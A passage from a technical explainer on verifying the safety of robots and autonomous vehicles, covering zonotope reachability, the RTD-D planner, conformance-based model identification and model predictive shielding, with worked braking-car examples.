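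Interval boxes are the family that takes the least computation, but they handle rotation badly. Suppose the possible states form a square and the dynamics rotate it by 45 degrees in each step. Because a box cannot tilt, the smallest box around the rotated square is 1.41 times as wide. After eight steps the real square is back where it started, while the box is 16 times as wide. Engineers call this the *wrapping effect*. Each step multiplies the excess from earlier steps, whereas each step in the braking example adds the same 1.5 metres.

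A *zonotope* avoids this problem. It is the set of all points c + β₁g₁ + … + β_p g_p whose coefficients β lie between −1 and 1, where c is the centre and the vectors g₁ to g_p are called generators. Two generators in a plane give a parallelogram, and a third can turn it into a hexagon. To rotate or stretch a zonotope, the computer multiplies the centre and the generators by a matrix, and the result is exact. To add another zonotope, such as one that describes a disturbance, it adds the two centres and appends the generators.

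*Towards Safe Reinforcement Learning with Reduced Conservativeness* (2026) uses zonotopes to represent the sets of states a drone could reach. It computes the next set by multiplying the current one by a matrix A, then adding the effects of all permitted actions and a disturbance set W. This requires linear dynamics. A real drone is not exactly linear, so the computed sets are guaranteed to contain its true state only if W is large enough to cover the difference.

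*Polynomial zonotopes* also allow products and powers of the coefficients, so they can represent curved sets. Althoff and colleagues compare what the basic operations cost in a system with n state variables:

| Shape | Rotating or stretching | Adding two sets | Squaring and multiplying variables |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intervals | Needs a larger box | Exact, about n operations | Needs a larger box |
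| Zonotopes | Exact, about n³ | Exact, about n | Needs a larger zonotope |
| Polynomial zonotopes | Exact, about n³ | Exact, about n | Exact, about n⁴ |

Zonotopes also gain generators with each step, so time and memory grow with the square of the number of steps. Replacing a zonotope with a slightly larger one that has fewer generators limits this growth, but the wrapping effect then returns, and shorter steps no longer guarantee a smaller error. For linear systems with constant matrices, Althoff and colleagues describe a way to reorder the calculation that avoids both problems.

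Even so, these methods suit systems with many variables. *From Zonotopes to Proof Certificates* (2025) notes that the computation many of them require grows polynomially with the number of variables. It grows exponentially for methods based on simulation and for methods that solve a Hamilton-Jacobi equation, which usually requires a grid over all states.

### What the polynomial terms buy

A common approach to nonlinear dynamics is to linearise them in each step and treat the error as an extra disturbance. The size of the error depends on the set of states, which in turn depends on the error. The computer therefore starts with a trial bound on the error, computes the set, and checks whether the bound covers the error on that set. If it doesn't, the computer enlarges the bound and tries again. *Sparse Polynomial Zonotopes* (Kochdumper and Althoff, 2019) keeps quadratic terms and bounds the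 remaining error this way. In its benchmarks, one to three rounds were enough.

One example of the benefit of polynomial terms is a single variable x that changes at the rate −x + x². It starts anywhere between −1 and 1, and the step lasts one second. If α is the starting value, the linear part contributes 0.368α and the quadratic part 0.632α². A zonotope cannot represent the α² term, so the computer replaces α² with an independent number between 0 and 1, and the sum then ranges from −0.368 to 1. A polynomial zonotope keeps both terms tied to the same α, which narrows the range to between −0.054 and 1.

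The algorithm still has to add a set to both ranges to account for how x² changes during the step. The equation's exact solution takes the starting value −1 to about −0.225, which is outside the narrower range. Without the added set, the more precise calculation would miss states that the system reaches.

A shape that takes more computation can shorten the whole proof if it avoids splitting the set into pieces. On a standard oscillator benchmark, polynomial zonotopes took 16.5 seconds and ordinary ones 9.3, but only the polynomial ones were tight enough to verify without splitting that the oscillator settles into a stable cycle. On a model of a car's drivetrain with 11 state variables, ordinary zonotopes needed splitting and took 221 seconds, while polynomial zonotopes took 15 seconds without it.

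Ordinary zonotopes can be enough if the designer chooses the coordinates well. *Certified Zonotopic Reachability Analysis for Trajectory Tracking on Lie Groups* (Huang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) computes how far disturbances can push an aircraft or quadrotor off its planned path. It uses coordinates in which the error dynamics are linear except where the disturbance enters. The resulting bounds were tighter than those from an interval method and from a method that uses a single ellipsoid for the whole flight. Under larger disturbances, the ellipsoid method found no valid bound for the same controller, but the zonotope method still found one.

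### What happens between time steps

A car may be clear of an obstacle at two successive checks and still have driven through it in between. To cover the whole interval between checks, Huang and colleagues take the sets at its two ends, form the smallest convex set that contains both, and enlarge the result by a box. The box bounds how far the real path can depart from a straight line between its endpoints.

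*Reachability-based Trajectory Design for Dynamic environments*, or RTD-D, instead puts a margin around the obstacles and limits the time between checks. This is the planner behind the not-at-fault guarantee of Vaskov and colleagues. Let v_rel be the robot's top speed plus the top speed of any obstacle, and let b_t be the part of the margin reserved for timing. The longest permitted time between checks is

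**2b_t / v_rel.**

If the robot passes two successive checks, it is more than b_t away from every obstacle at both times. A collision in between would require a relative movement of more than 2b_t, to close that distance and open it again, and the time between checks is too short for that.

In the outdoor trials, the robot drove at up to 3 m/s and the obstacles at up to 1.5 m/s, so v_rel is 4.5 m/s. With a timing margin of 10 centimetres, the planner must check at least every 0.044 seconds, which divides a two-second plan into 45 intervals. Doubling the margin would halve the number of checks but enlarge every obstacle by another 10 centimetres on each side.

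The planner similarly checks only points on the outlines of obstacles, spaced at most 2b apart, where b is a second margin. A corner of a rectangular robot can poke between two such points by at most b, so the margin covers this.

### Planning with a simple model of a complicated robot

RTD-D also has to account for the difference between two models. The detailed model of its electric vehicle includes position, heading, steering angle and speed. Optimising over this model is too slow while the robot is driving, so the planner uses a simple model in which the robot follows a circular arc and then brakes to a stop. Two numbers, together called k, set the arc's steering and speed.

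The robot cannot follow these arcs exactly, so Vaskov and colleagues assume a *tracking-error bound*, a function g that limits how fast the detailed model can drift from the arc. In each coordinate, the distance between the detailed model and the arc at time t is at most the integral of g from 0 to t. Adding a suitable disturbance, never larger than g, to the simple model can therefore reproduce any path of the detailed one. This means that a reachable set that covers the simple model under every such disturbance also contains the detailed model.

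The computer calculates this set before the robot moves by solving three optimisation problems, for the moving, braking and stopped phases. The results are polynomials of degree ten in time, position and k, whose combined value w is at least 1 wherever the robot might be. While the robot is driving, the planner only has to evaluate these polynomials. If w is 1 or more at a point on an obstacle's outline at the time of a check, the planner rules out that k. It may also rule out some safe arcs, because w can reach 1 at places the robot never visits.

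The detailed model only approximates the robot. Its predicted position may be off by up to ε, which was 10 centimetres for both robots, and the planner enlarges every obstacle by this amount as well. Vaskov and colleagues estimated ε from motion-capture and localisation data, and they fitted g to simulations of the detailed model. Their theorems assume that both bounds hold.

The robot must also see far enough ahead. If a plan lasts t_f seconds and the planner has τ_plan seconds to find the next one, the sensors need a range of at least

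**(t_f + τ_plan) · v_rel + 2ε.**

The robot and an obstacle can approach each other by τ_plan · v_rel while the planner is working and by another t_f · v_rel during the next plan. Each stage adds an error of up to ε. With half a second of planning time, two-second plans and the speeds above, the range must be at least 2.5 × 4.5 + 0.2 = 11.45 metres.

The robot is never at fault if its sensors have this range, the bounds hold, the predictions contain every obstacle, and it starts with a valid plan.

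### How the planner performed

Vaskov and colleagues compared RTD-D with a state lattice planner, which searches a graph of possible manoeuvres. Each planner had half a second to make each plan. A simulated Segway crossed a 20-by-10-metre area in 1,000 trials with one to ten moving obstacles, and the electric vehicle did the same in an area 60 metres long.

| Robot | Planner | Trials with an at-fault collision | Trials that reached the goal | Average speed |
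|---|---|---|---|---|
| Segway | RTD-D | 0% | 100% | 1.17 m/s |
| Segway | State lattice | 7.6% | 92.4% | 1.37 m/s |
| Electric vehicle | RTD-D | 0% | 90.7% | 2.18 m/s |
| Electric vehicle | State lattice | 17.2% | 77.3% | 2.87 m/s |

In trials where both planners reached the goal, RTD-D was 15 per cent slower with the Segway and 24 per cent slower with the electric vehicle. The electric vehicle cannot reverse, so obstacles sometimes trapped it.

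The state lattice planner also had a margin around obstacles. Vaskov and colleagues widened it until collisions fell below 10 per cent of trials for the Segway and 20 per cent for the electric vehicle. The electric vehicle needed a margin of 2.77 metres and still crashed in about one trial in six. RTD-D's fixed margins came to only 20 centimetres in simulation, because its reachable set accounts for the tracking error of each arc.

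In the simulations, ε was zero and the detailed model served as the real robot. The absence of collisions therefore supports the proof and the code but is little evidence that the model contains a physical robot's behavior. The hardware runs come closer to testing this. The Segway drove indoors at up to 1.5 m/s among as many as three obstacles, and the electric vehicle overtook obstacles outdoors at up to 3 m/s with a safety driver on board. However, the moving obstacles were simulated, so these runs didn't test whether the robots could detect and predict real ones.

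### Too large or too small

In the braking example, the extra 6 metres make the car brake half a second early. A looser model would reduce performance further, but the guarantee would still hold.

A missing behaviour invalidates the guarantee, even if the omission looks small. *Reachable Sets for Safe, Real-Time Manipulator Trajectory Design* (Holmes, Kousik and colleagues, 2020) extends the approach of RTD-D to a robot arm. It computes a reachable set for each joint in advance and combines these sets while the arm is working. Each set covers a whole time interval, so the spacing of checks no longer matters. But the sets describe the planned motion and leave out tracking error, on the grounds that existing controllers can follow such plans to within about 0.01 radians. On an arm one metre long, an error of that size in the shoulder moves the hand by a centimetre. The arm never crashed in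 simulation or on hardware, but the proof doesn't cover a plan that passes within a few millimetres of a shelf.

Traffic planners can lose containment by narrowing their predictions. *Hope for the Best, Prepare for the Worst* (2026) presents a planner for cars that cannot see the whole road. Its safety argument assumes that the reachable sets are exact or over-approximated. In practice, the planner limits these sets to movements that traffic rules allow, so a driver who breaks a rule can end up outside them.

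Omitting disturbances from a model can make a planner much less safe. *Online, Reachability-Aware, Sampling-Based Motion Planning* (2026) ran two planners 540 times each on a simulated racetrack with random disturbances. The planner that ignored the disturbances crashed 141 times, while the one that had valid bounds on their size crashed 26 times. In 25 of those 26 crashes, the car started so close to the edge of the track that probably no action could have saved it.

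Excess in one part of a model can also hide an omission in another. Suppose the car in the braking example starts to brake 30 metres from the barrier, as the model requires. The model assumes that the car can brake at 3 m/s² or more, but the extra 6 metres let it stop in time at only 2.4 m/s². At 2 m/s² it hits the barrier at almost 5 m/s. If an engineer then shortens the time steps to a tenth of a second and lets the car start braking at 24.6 metres, it needs at least 2.9 m/s² to stop in time. A car with slightly worn brakes that had always stopped in time would now hit the barrier, even though the new calculation is more accurate.

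## Showing that the model contains the real system

The calculations in the braking example assume that full braking reduces speed by 3 to 5 m/s every second. Engineers have to support that assumption with measurements and physics.

Lützow and Althoff (2024) point out in *Reachset-Conformant System Identification* that engineers can use measurements to check whether a model contains the runs they have recorded, but not to prove that it contains all others. Engineers can still estimate how likely the next run is to fall outside the model, and state the conditions under which the estimate holds. Before they collect any data, however, they have to decide what the model must reproduce.

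### Three kinds of conformance

Lützow, Kochenderfer and Althoff define three conformance relations in *Data-Driven Identification of Uncertainty Sets with Conformance Guarantees*. Each compares the model with the real system under the same planned start and the same planned sequence of inputs, such as braking commands. A *trace* is the sequence of outputs measured during a run. In the braking example, the output could be the gap to the barrier, while the state also includes the speed.

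| Relation | What the model must be able to produce | What carries over to the real system |
|---|---|---|
| Reachset conformance | At each time step, every output that the real system can have at that step | Claims that an output never occurs, such as "the gap is never negative" |
| Trace conformance | Every complete sequence of outputs | Also claims about the order of events, such as "once the gap is below 10 metres, it stops shrinking within two seconds" |
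| Simulation conformance | Every complete sequence of states and outputs together | Also claims about states, such as "the car is never faster than 5 m/s near the barrier" |

Each relation implies the ones above it. A pendulum example shows how the first two differ. Suppose a single disturbance moves a pendulum from rest to an angle of either a or −a, where it stays for the next step. The two measured angles are then either (a, a) or (−a, −a). The set of possible angles is {a, −a} at both steps, so checking only these sets would also allow the sequence (a, −a), which the pendulum cannot produce.

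The stronger relations are harder to establish. Trace conformance usually requires a more detailed model or one with more uncertainty, and simulation conformance also requires measurements of the full state.

### Why a feedback policy needs more than matching sets

Lützow and Althoff describe reachset conformance as necessary and sufficient for transferring safety properties from a model to a real system. Their definition compares the model and the system under inputs fixed in advance, but a policy chooses inputs based on the current state, so safety properties can fail to transfer.

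In one example system, the state is a single number. A disturbance first moves it to x₁ = a or x₁ = −a. The policy then applies an input u, and a second, independent disturbance takes the state to x₂ = u + a or x₂ = u − a. A model that leaves out the second disturbance might instead predict x₂ = x₁ + u.

| | Possible x₂ if u is fixed in advance | Possible x₂ if u = −x₁ |
|---|---|---|
| Real system | u − a or u + a | −2a, 0 or 2a |
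| Model | u − a or u + a | 0 |

For every fixed input, the model and the real system have the same reachable sets, so the model is reachset-conformant. Under the feedback policy u = −x₁, the model predicts that the input cancels the disturbance. In the real system, the first disturbance can be a and the second −a, which gives x₂ = −2a. If states with magnitude above 1.5a are unsafe, the policy could be proved safe using this model and still fail in the real system.

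Trace conformance rules this model out because, with u = 0, the real system can produce the sequence a, −a and the model cannot. Trace conformance also carries over to feedback under any policy that uses only the measured outputs. If the inputs that such a policy chose in a real run had been fixed in advance, the same disturbances would have produced the same outputs, so the model can also produce those outputs from those inputs. The policy would see the same outputs in the model and choose the same inputs, so the real run is also a run of the model under feedback.

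A policy that reads states as well as outputs needs simulation conformance. The earlier containment formula for two cars tests for this by comparing full states one step at a time from every possible state. In the example above, the model fails that test immediately, because it allows only one next state from x₁ = a and the real system has two.

Engineers who compute a policy automatically often divide the states into a grid of cells, so that the policy needs to know only which cell the system is in. *Feedback Refinement Relations for the Synthesis of Symbolic Controllers* (Reissig, Weber and Rungger, 2015) defines the relation that makes this safe. As stated in *Compositional abstraction refinement for control synthesis* (2017), it requires that, for every real state and every input the model allows in that state's cell, each possible next state lies in a cell that the model lists as a successor.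 Reissig and colleagues prove that this condition is necessary and sufficient for connecting the policy to the real system through only a device that reports the cell. Policies based on the more common simulation relations may need the exact state and may have to include the whole model, which can have millions of states.

A policy that looks good on a conformant model can still make the real machine unstable. Liu, Schürmann and Althoff (2021), in *Reachability-based Identification, Analysis, and Control Synthesis of Robot Systems*, often ran into this problem when computing policies for a six-joint robot arm. If the model was too simple, the optimisation produced a policy that would have destabilised the arm. Reachset conformance does not transfer stability from the model to the machine, and the recorded runs had not excited the motions that the model left out. Provoking unstable motion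 to record it could endanger the robot and its operator.

Their remedy is to fit a model and a policy to the recorded runs, run the robot with that policy, and check whether the new runs also lie within the model's sets. If some don't, they add the new runs to the data and start again. This tests the model on the inputs that the policy produces, though only for the runs they record.

### Fitting the uncertainty to recorded runs

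An older approach, set-membership identification, fixes the size of the disturbances in advance and searches for model parameters consistent with every measurement. Liu and colleagues note that on real robot arms it often finds no such parameters. Engineers then have to enlarge the assumed disturbances by hand, and some also discard measurements that look like outliers. Discarding them is risky in a safety model, because the model has to contain rare departures from the usual behaviour.

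The 2026 framework of Lützow, Kochenderfer and Althoff, called ConfID, works in the opposite direction. It keeps a *nominal model*, which predicts a single outcome, and calculates how much uncertainty to add. The engineer chooses where uncertainty may enter, for example in the motor torque or the sensor readings. Each source i may then deviate from its nominal value by up to αᵢ in either direction, and a computer finds the smallest suitable values by solving

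**minimise γ₁α₁ + … + γ_dα_d, such that every recorded run has deviations within ±α that reproduce it.**

The weight γᵢ measures how much source i enlarges the predicted output sets. After linearisation, the goal and the constraints are linear in the unknowns, so the task is a *linear program*, a type of optimisation problem that computers can solve reliably even with many unknowns.

The three conformance relations differ only in what "reproduce" means. Reachset conformance allows each time step of a run to use its own set of deviations, while trace conformance requires a single set for the whole run. For simulation conformance, the program restarts the model from the measured state at every step and looks for deviations that lead to the next measured state and output.

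In the braking example, suppose the car loses 4 m/s in each second of full braking under the nominal model, and the real loss may differ by up to α. Engineers record 99 test stops, and the car loses between 3.0 and 4.8 m/s in every full second of braking. The smallest α that covers all the stops is 1, which gives a range of 3 to 5 m/s.

A better nominal model needs less added uncertainty. Liu and colleagues fitted six models of their robot arm to the same data. The simplest contained only the motion of the joints, while the most detailed also included the communication delay and the algorithm that estimates joint speeds. The added detail reduced the total size of the predicted sets for the first joint from 0.0322 to 0.0022.

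Nonlinear models require an extra step because ConfID fits the uncertainty to a linearised version of the model. With the same uncertainty, the nonlinear model may be unable to reproduce some of the recorded runs, so ConfID adds enough uncertainty to offset the linearisation error.

The method used to compute the reachable sets also matters. If an engineer checks the recorded runs against sets that are larger than the model's true reachable sets, and later proves safety with a tighter method, some of those runs may lie outside the sets used in the proof. Lützow and Althoff therefore require the verification method to be the same as the one used for the conformance check, or to give larger sets.

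### How likely the next run is to fall outside

A model that covers every recorded run may still miss the next one. ConfID limits this risk with *scenario theory*, which relates the number of fitted values to the number of recorded runs. If d is the number of uncertainty sizes that the program fits and n is the number of runs, the expected probability that the model covers a new run is at least

**1 − d/(n + 1).**

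Roughly speaking, at most d of the recorded runs determine the solution, and removing any of the others would not change it. A new run is no more likely than a recorded one to be among the runs that determine the solution. The 99 test stops with a single fitted value give a probability of at least 1 − 1/100, or 99 per cent.

This is an average over all the data sets the engineers might have recorded, and an unlucky set can give a worse model. A second bound limits how often that happens. For a single value fitted to n recorded runs, the confidence that at most a fraction ε of future runs will fall outside the model is at least 1 − (1 − ε)ⁿ. With 99 stops, the engineers can be 99.4 per cent confident that no more than one stop in twenty will fall outside the model. To be 99 per cent confident that no more than one in a million will, they would need about 4.6 million stops.

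More fitted values require more runs. The pendulum in the ConfID experiments has five fitted values. With 500 runs, the confidence that the model covers at least 95 per cent of new runs exceeds 99.9999 per cent. Raising the coverage to at least 98 per cent at the same confidence takes about 1,160 runs.

Neither bound requires knowing how the disturbances are distributed, but both assume that the recorded and future runs are independent samples from the same conditions. If the engineers made all 99 stops on dry roads, the bounds do not cover winter roads. If test drivers chose unusually demanding manoeuvres, the bounds apply to runs chosen the same way, which may differ from everyday driving.

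### What the experiments found

*Data-Driven Identification of Uncertainty Sets with Conformance Guarantees* tests ConfID on a simulated pendulum, a simulated quadrotor that moves in a vertical plane, and recorded movements of a six-joint KUKA industrial robot. The simulated pendulum is deliberately made 5 per cent longer than in its nominal model, and the quadrotor is given 5 per cent more mass and moment of inertia. In the main comparison, each model was fitted to 200 runs and tested on 100 new ones, and this was repeated 50 times.

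The pendulum results show how much the choice of relation matters:

| Relation used to fit the model | New runs covered: reachset | New runs covered: trace | New runs covered: simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reachset | 99% | 0% | 0% |
| Trace | 99% | 98% | 5% |
| Simulation | 100% | 100% | 99% |

The first model contains nearly every measurement step by step but cannot reproduce a single complete run. Using it to judge a feedback policy would risk the mistake in the example above. For the quadrotor, trace conformance made the predicted sets only 1 per cent wider than reachset conformance did, while simulation conformance made them 67 per cent wider.

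Trace conformance also took less computing time than reachset conformance. For quadrotor runs of 20 steps, the reachset program took 98 seconds on average, the trace program 4.8 seconds and the simulation program 1.2 seconds. The reachset program is slowest because it needs separate deviations for every time step. There is therefore little reason to use reachset conformance, the weaker relation, for a feedback policy that uses only outputs.

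One of the two baselines draws the smallest box around the nominal model's prediction errors and rescales it using held-out runs. When the goal was trace conformance, this method covered 91 per cent of new quadrotor runs and ConfID covered 97 per cent, even though the box method's sets were about 29 per cent wider. On the robot data, the box method covered 96 per cent and ConfID 98 per cent, and the box method's sets were about 10 per cent wider.

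The other baseline solves the same linear program on part of the data and uses the rest for rescaling. Its sets were about as large as ConfID's, but its coverage varied more. In the reachset test on the quadrotor, ConfID covered at least 90 per cent of new runs in all 50 repetitions. The rescaled version fell below 90 per cent in up to 12 repetitions, and the box method did so in up to 16.

The theoretical bounds also held. In 2,400 repetitions with the pendulum, coverage fell below the bound for 99 per cent confidence five times, while the theory permits about 24. The correction for linearisation error mattered most for simulation conformance. Without it, coverage of the quadrotor fell from about 90 to 70 per cent as the disturbances grew. The correction raised coverage to about 96 per cent and made the sets up to 30 per cent larger.

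Friction in the robot's joints changes very steeply near zero speed, and for the simulation-conformant models the bound on the linearisation error grew uncontrollably over several steps. The robot's guarantees also apply only to filtered signals sampled every tenth of a second, so they do not cover a brief jerk that the filter removes.

### Joining models of separate parts

A car manufacturer may buy the hydraulic unit from one supplier and the brake pads from another, and want to test each before a complete car exists. *Compositional Reachset-Conformant Modeling for Managing Uncertainty in the Development of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Lützow, Urbano and colleagues, 2026) proves that reachset-conformant models of the parts combine into a reachset-conformant model of the whole when the parts are connected in series, in parallel or in a feedback loop.

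The example with u = −x₁ does not contradict the result for feedback, because the combined model feeds back the whole reachable set. Since x₁ can be a or −a, the model allows the input to be −a or a, whichever value x₁ took. It therefore predicts that x₂ can be −2a, 0 or 2a, which matches the real system.

The drawback is that the model does not capture how feedback corrects errors. Suppose a policy halves a deviation x in every step by applying the input u = −x/2. If x lies between −1 and 1, u lies between −0.5 and 0.5. A calculation that treats x and u as unrelated gives a range of −1.5 to 1.5 for the next step, while the true range is −0.5 to 0.5. The predicted range grows by half in every step, so after ten steps it is more than 57 times as wide as at the start. The theorem is still safe to apply, but it is of little use for long runs of a system that relies on feedback.

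The coverage bounds combine too. The whole model can miss a run only if at least one of its parts does, so its probability of a miss is at most the sum of theirs. If every part has n recorded runs, the formula above applies to the whole model, with d as the total number of values fitted across all the parts.

Lützow and colleagues demonstrate the approach on a test bench for car brakes. They recorded eight stops at different temperatures, with dry, wet or corroded brakes. A conventional model needs different parameters for each condition, and even a coarse division gives 96 combinations to measure. A single conformant model, fitted to six of the stops, also covered the other two.

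This shows that the method works but provides almost no statistical guarantee, as the paper acknowledges. With six runs and six fitted values, the bound is 1 − 6/7, or 14 per cent. Joining a neural-network model of the hydraulics to a friction model raises the number of fitted values to 21. With eight runs, the formula then gives a negative number, which guarantees nothing. A 99 per cent bound for this combined model would require 2,099 runs.

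Tests on the bench also showed how a software update can break containment. When the engineers doubled one gain in the pressure controller, the pressure rose faster between 0.2 and 0.4 seconds after the start than the old model allowed. They recorded one new stop and enlarged the uncertainty to cover it, without repeating the earlier measurements. If no new data exist after a change, Lützow and colleagues suggest enlarging the uncertainty by a margin based on engineering judgement, but the model then has no statistical guarantee until new measurements are available.

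### Ranges taken from physics

A brake bench slows a spinning mass, with no tyre on a road. For the road, engineers usually rely on ranges derived from physics, such as the braking limits in RSS. *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World* (Koopman, Osyk and Weast, 2019) examines what these limits leave out.

The force that stops a car cannot exceed μ times the force that presses its tyres onto the road, where μ is the coefficient of friction. A slope makes braking harder in two ways, because it reduces the pressing force and gravity pulls the car downhill. If friction is the only limit, a car on a downhill slope of angle θ can decelerate at

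**g(μ cos θ − sin θ),**

where g is 9.81 m/s². Suppose the tyres allow 3 m/s² on a level road, which corresponds to μ = 0.306. On a downhill gradient of 10 per cent, the same tyres allow only 2.0 m/s².

Cornering also uses some of the tyres' friction. A car that follows a bend with a radius of 60 metres at 12 m/s needs a sideways acceleration of 2.4 m/s². If the tyres can provide 3 m/s² in total, only 1.8 m/s² remains for braking at that speed. A range measured on a straight, level track may therefore not cover an ordinary hill or bend, even in good weather.

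RSS also needs an upper limit on how hard the car ahead can brake. Most vehicles are not designed to brake at more than 1 g, but Koopman and colleagues doubt that this holds for every vehicle on public roads. Some tyres and surfaces have a coefficient of friction above 1, and owners can fit better brakes or tyres. The two cars may also meet different surfaces on the same few metres of road. In snow, the leader can brake in a cleared tyre track while the follower, slightly to one side, is on ice.

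The RSS distance formula also relies on the follower braking less sharply than the leader, and it can give too small a gap if the follower brakes harder. Suppose both cars travel at 20 m/s. The follower may accelerate at 2 m/s² for one second and then brakes at 8 m/s², while the leader brakes at 4 m/s² throughout. The original formula gives a safe gap of 1.25 metres, but the follower gains 7.5 metres on the leader before their speeds are equal, so it needs at least that much space. Koopman and colleagues add a term for this case.

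A designer could avoid doubtful limits by assuming the worst conditions everywhere, but the resulting gaps are enormous. Koopman and colleagues calculate them for two cars at 25 m/s, with a response time of half a second and a leader that may brake at up to 1 g:

| Weakest braking assumed for the follower | Safe gap |
|---|---|
| 0.6 g | 40.5 m |
| 0.3 g | 100.1 m |
| 0.05 g | 695.3 m |

Nobody would accept a gap of almost 700 metres on a dry summer road.

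### The braking car on ice

On a patch of ice, the car in the braking example may decelerate at only 2 m/s². If it starts to brake 30 metres from the barrier, as the model permits, it needs 12²/(2 × 2) = 36 metres to stop, so it hits the barrier at about 4.9 m/s.

The safety check passed because the model does not contain a car that loses only 2 m/s per second. The mismatch becomes visible after one second of braking, when the car is moving at 10 m/s and the model allows at most 9. By then the car has travelled 11 metres. It needs another 25 to stop and has only 19, so a monitor that detected the mismatch then would be too late to prevent the crash.

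A wider range, 2 to 5 m/s per second, would cover the ice. With one-second steps, the longest stopping distance in the model would then be 12 + 10 + 8 + 6 + 4 + 2 = 42 metres, so the car would have to brake 12 metres earlier on every road, including dry ones.

To avoid this, Koopman and colleagues propose dividing a vehicle's permitted driving conditions into many small regions, which they call *micro-operational design domains*. One region might be flat, dry road and another an icy hill. Each region has its own limits on friction and slope, and engineers prove safety separately for each. The vehicle estimates which region it is in and applies the matching limits.

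This keeps the gaps short in good conditions, but the guarantee then depends on the vehicle choosing the right region and changing regions early enough. If the car in the example detects the ice only 30 metres from the barrier, it cannot stop in time, even if it switches to the correct limits. Koopman and colleagues therefore want vehicles to act on warning signs, for example by slowing down before a bridge when the temperature is close to freezing. A small reduction in speed, to 10 m/s, would let the car stop in time, because its stopping distance on ice in the model is then 10 + 8 + 6 + 4 + 2 = 30 metres.

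## Proving safety for all time with a backup action

A computer can calculate reachable sets for a few seconds ahead, but a guarantee modulo faults has to hold forever. *Model predictive shielding* extends the guarantee with a simple backup, such as braking to a stop. Before each action, the shield checks whether the backup would still work afterwards. The policy may take the action only if it would; otherwise, the shield uses the backup immediately, while it still works.

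### The algorithm

*Safe Human-Interactive Control via Shielding* adapts this method to a robot that shares the road with a person. The two act in turn, and the shield carries out these steps whenever it is the robot's turn:

1. Take the action that the learned policy proposes and calculate the state right after the robot's move.
2. Form a set that contains only this state.
3. Move the set forward k times with the over-approximated model. Each time, the human may take any action from the human backup set, and the robot takes its backup action.
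4. If every set is safe and the last contains only *safe equilibrium states*, let the proposed action through.
5. Otherwise, take the backup action.

A safe equilibrium state is a safe state that the backup actions leave unchanged. For example, two stopped cars with enough space between them are in such a state, because braking does not move a stopped car. If both agents keep taking backup actions, the system stays in that state forever, so a check over k rounds covers all later rounds.

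A state in which the human acts next is *recoverable* if the system stays safe and reaches a safe equilibrium within k rounds when the robot takes its backup action at every turn, whatever actions the human takes from the backup set. The check can reject a recoverable state because the model's sets are too large, but it never accepts an unrecoverable state if containment holds.

### The braking car from 90 metres

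In the braking example, the unknown brake strength enters the check in the same way as the human's choice of backup action, although there is no second agent. Suppose the car is 90 metres from the barrier and travelling at 12 m/s, the learned policy always proposes to hold this speed, and k is 4.

| Gap now | Gap after holding for 1 second | Smallest gap after then braking to a stop | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
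| 90 m | 78 m | 48 m | Hold |
| 78 m | 66 m | 36 m | Hold |
| 66 m | 54 m | 24 m | Hold |
| 54 m | 42 m | 12 m | Hold |
| 42 m | 30 m | 0 m | Hold |
| 30 m | 18 m | −12 m | Brake |

At 42 metres, holding leaves a gap of 30 metres. From there, the model predicts these sets under full braking:

| Seconds of braking | Gap | Speed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18 m | 7 to 9 m/s |
| 2 | 9 to 11 m | 2 to 6 m/s |
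| 3 | 3 to 9 m | 0 to 3 m/s |
| 4 | 0 to 9 m | 0 m/s |

The gap is never negative and the car is stationary at the end, so the shield accepts. One second later, holding would leave a gap of only 18 metres. The gap would then be 6 metres after one second of braking and between −3 and −1 metres after two, so the shield rejects holding and the car brakes.

With the weakest permitted braking, the car stops right at the barrier. If the brakes deliver 5 m/s² instead, the car is 11 metres from the barrier after two seconds and moving at 2 m/s. The shield then lets the policy hold the car's speed again, because the car needs at most 2 metres to stop. The car continues for four seconds, until it is 3 metres from the barrier, and then brakes to a stop 1 metre away.

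The number of rounds k must be large enough to cover the slowest permitted stop. With k = 3, a car at 12 m/s would fail the check at any distance, because it may need four seconds to stop. A car that started from rest under this shield could never go faster than 9 m/s.

### Why one check per step is enough

Suppose the car is in a recoverable state. If the shield accepts the proposed action, it has checked that the next state is recoverable. If the shield rejects the action, the car brakes, and the next state is one step further along a stop already known to be safe, so it is recoverable too. By induction, every state the car reaches is recoverable and therefore safe. The start state only has to be recoverable, so the car can begin at 12 m/s.

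Bastani (2019) proved this for known, deterministic dynamics in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Nonlinear Dynamics via Model Predictive Shielding*. With such dynamics, the shield can simulate a single run instead of a sequence of sets. Earlier shields often relied on a proof that covered every state and was completed before the robot moved. The time this takes can grow exponentially with the number of state variables. Bastani's shield checks only the state the robot is about to enter, and each check takes time proportional to the number of simulated steps. If a check takes too long, the shield can treat it as failed without losing safety.

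Bastani tested the method on a simulated cart that must move right while keeping a pole within 0.15 radians of vertical. The learned policy was trained on 200-step runs and was always safe in runs of that length. In 1,000-step runs, almost none of the states visited were safe without the shield, but all were safe with it. The theorem does not strictly cover this experiment, because Bastani used a polynomial approximation of the cart's dynamics to find the region where the pole can be balanced indefinitely.

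### What changes when the other agent is a person

This induction fails for a human driver, who has to take a backup action only when no safe plan is left.

Suppose a robot and a driver approach a junction on crossing roads, and both could still stop. The driver accelerates to get through first. If both braked now, he might stop in the middle of the junction and the robot might run into him, so the state is no longer recoverable. But he can still continue across the junction, and this plan works even if the robot brakes.

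The proof therefore has to allow for two ways of staying safe. Let x₀ be the start state, y₁ the state after the robot's first move and x₁ the state after the human's reply, so that the run is x₀, y₁, x₁, y₂, x₂ and so on. The human has a *safe plan* at yₜ if some plan has a value above minus infinity, which means that it avoids every unsafe state whichever anticipated actions the robot takes. The proof shows that the following holds at every t:

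**the human has a safe plan at yₜ, or yₜ₊₁ is recoverable.**

The robot does not need to determine which of the two is true, because the shield checks only recoverability. The human's plans are used only in the proof.

### The complete proof

The theorem states that the shielded policy is safe modulo faults if containment holds, the run starts in a safe equilibrium state, and the human satisfies the three assumptions about rewards, anticipated robot actions and backup actions. The proof combines three facts.

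**Any action the shield allows other than the backup leads to a recoverable state.** The shield allows such an action only if the check succeeds. Containment means that the sets in the check include every state the backup actions could actually lead to. If those sets are safe and end in equilibrium, every real run under the backup actions is also safe and ends in equilibrium. This is the only step of the proof that uses containment.

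**If yₜ is recoverable and the human takes a backup action, then xₜ is safe and yₜ₊₁ is recoverable.** The state xₜ is safe because it lies on one of the stops that make yₜ recoverable. If the robot takes its backup action, every possible stop from yₜ₊₁ is the remainder of a stop from yₜ plus one extra round at equilibrium, so yₜ₊₁ is recoverable. If the robot takes any other action, yₜ₊₁ is recoverable because the shield has checked it.

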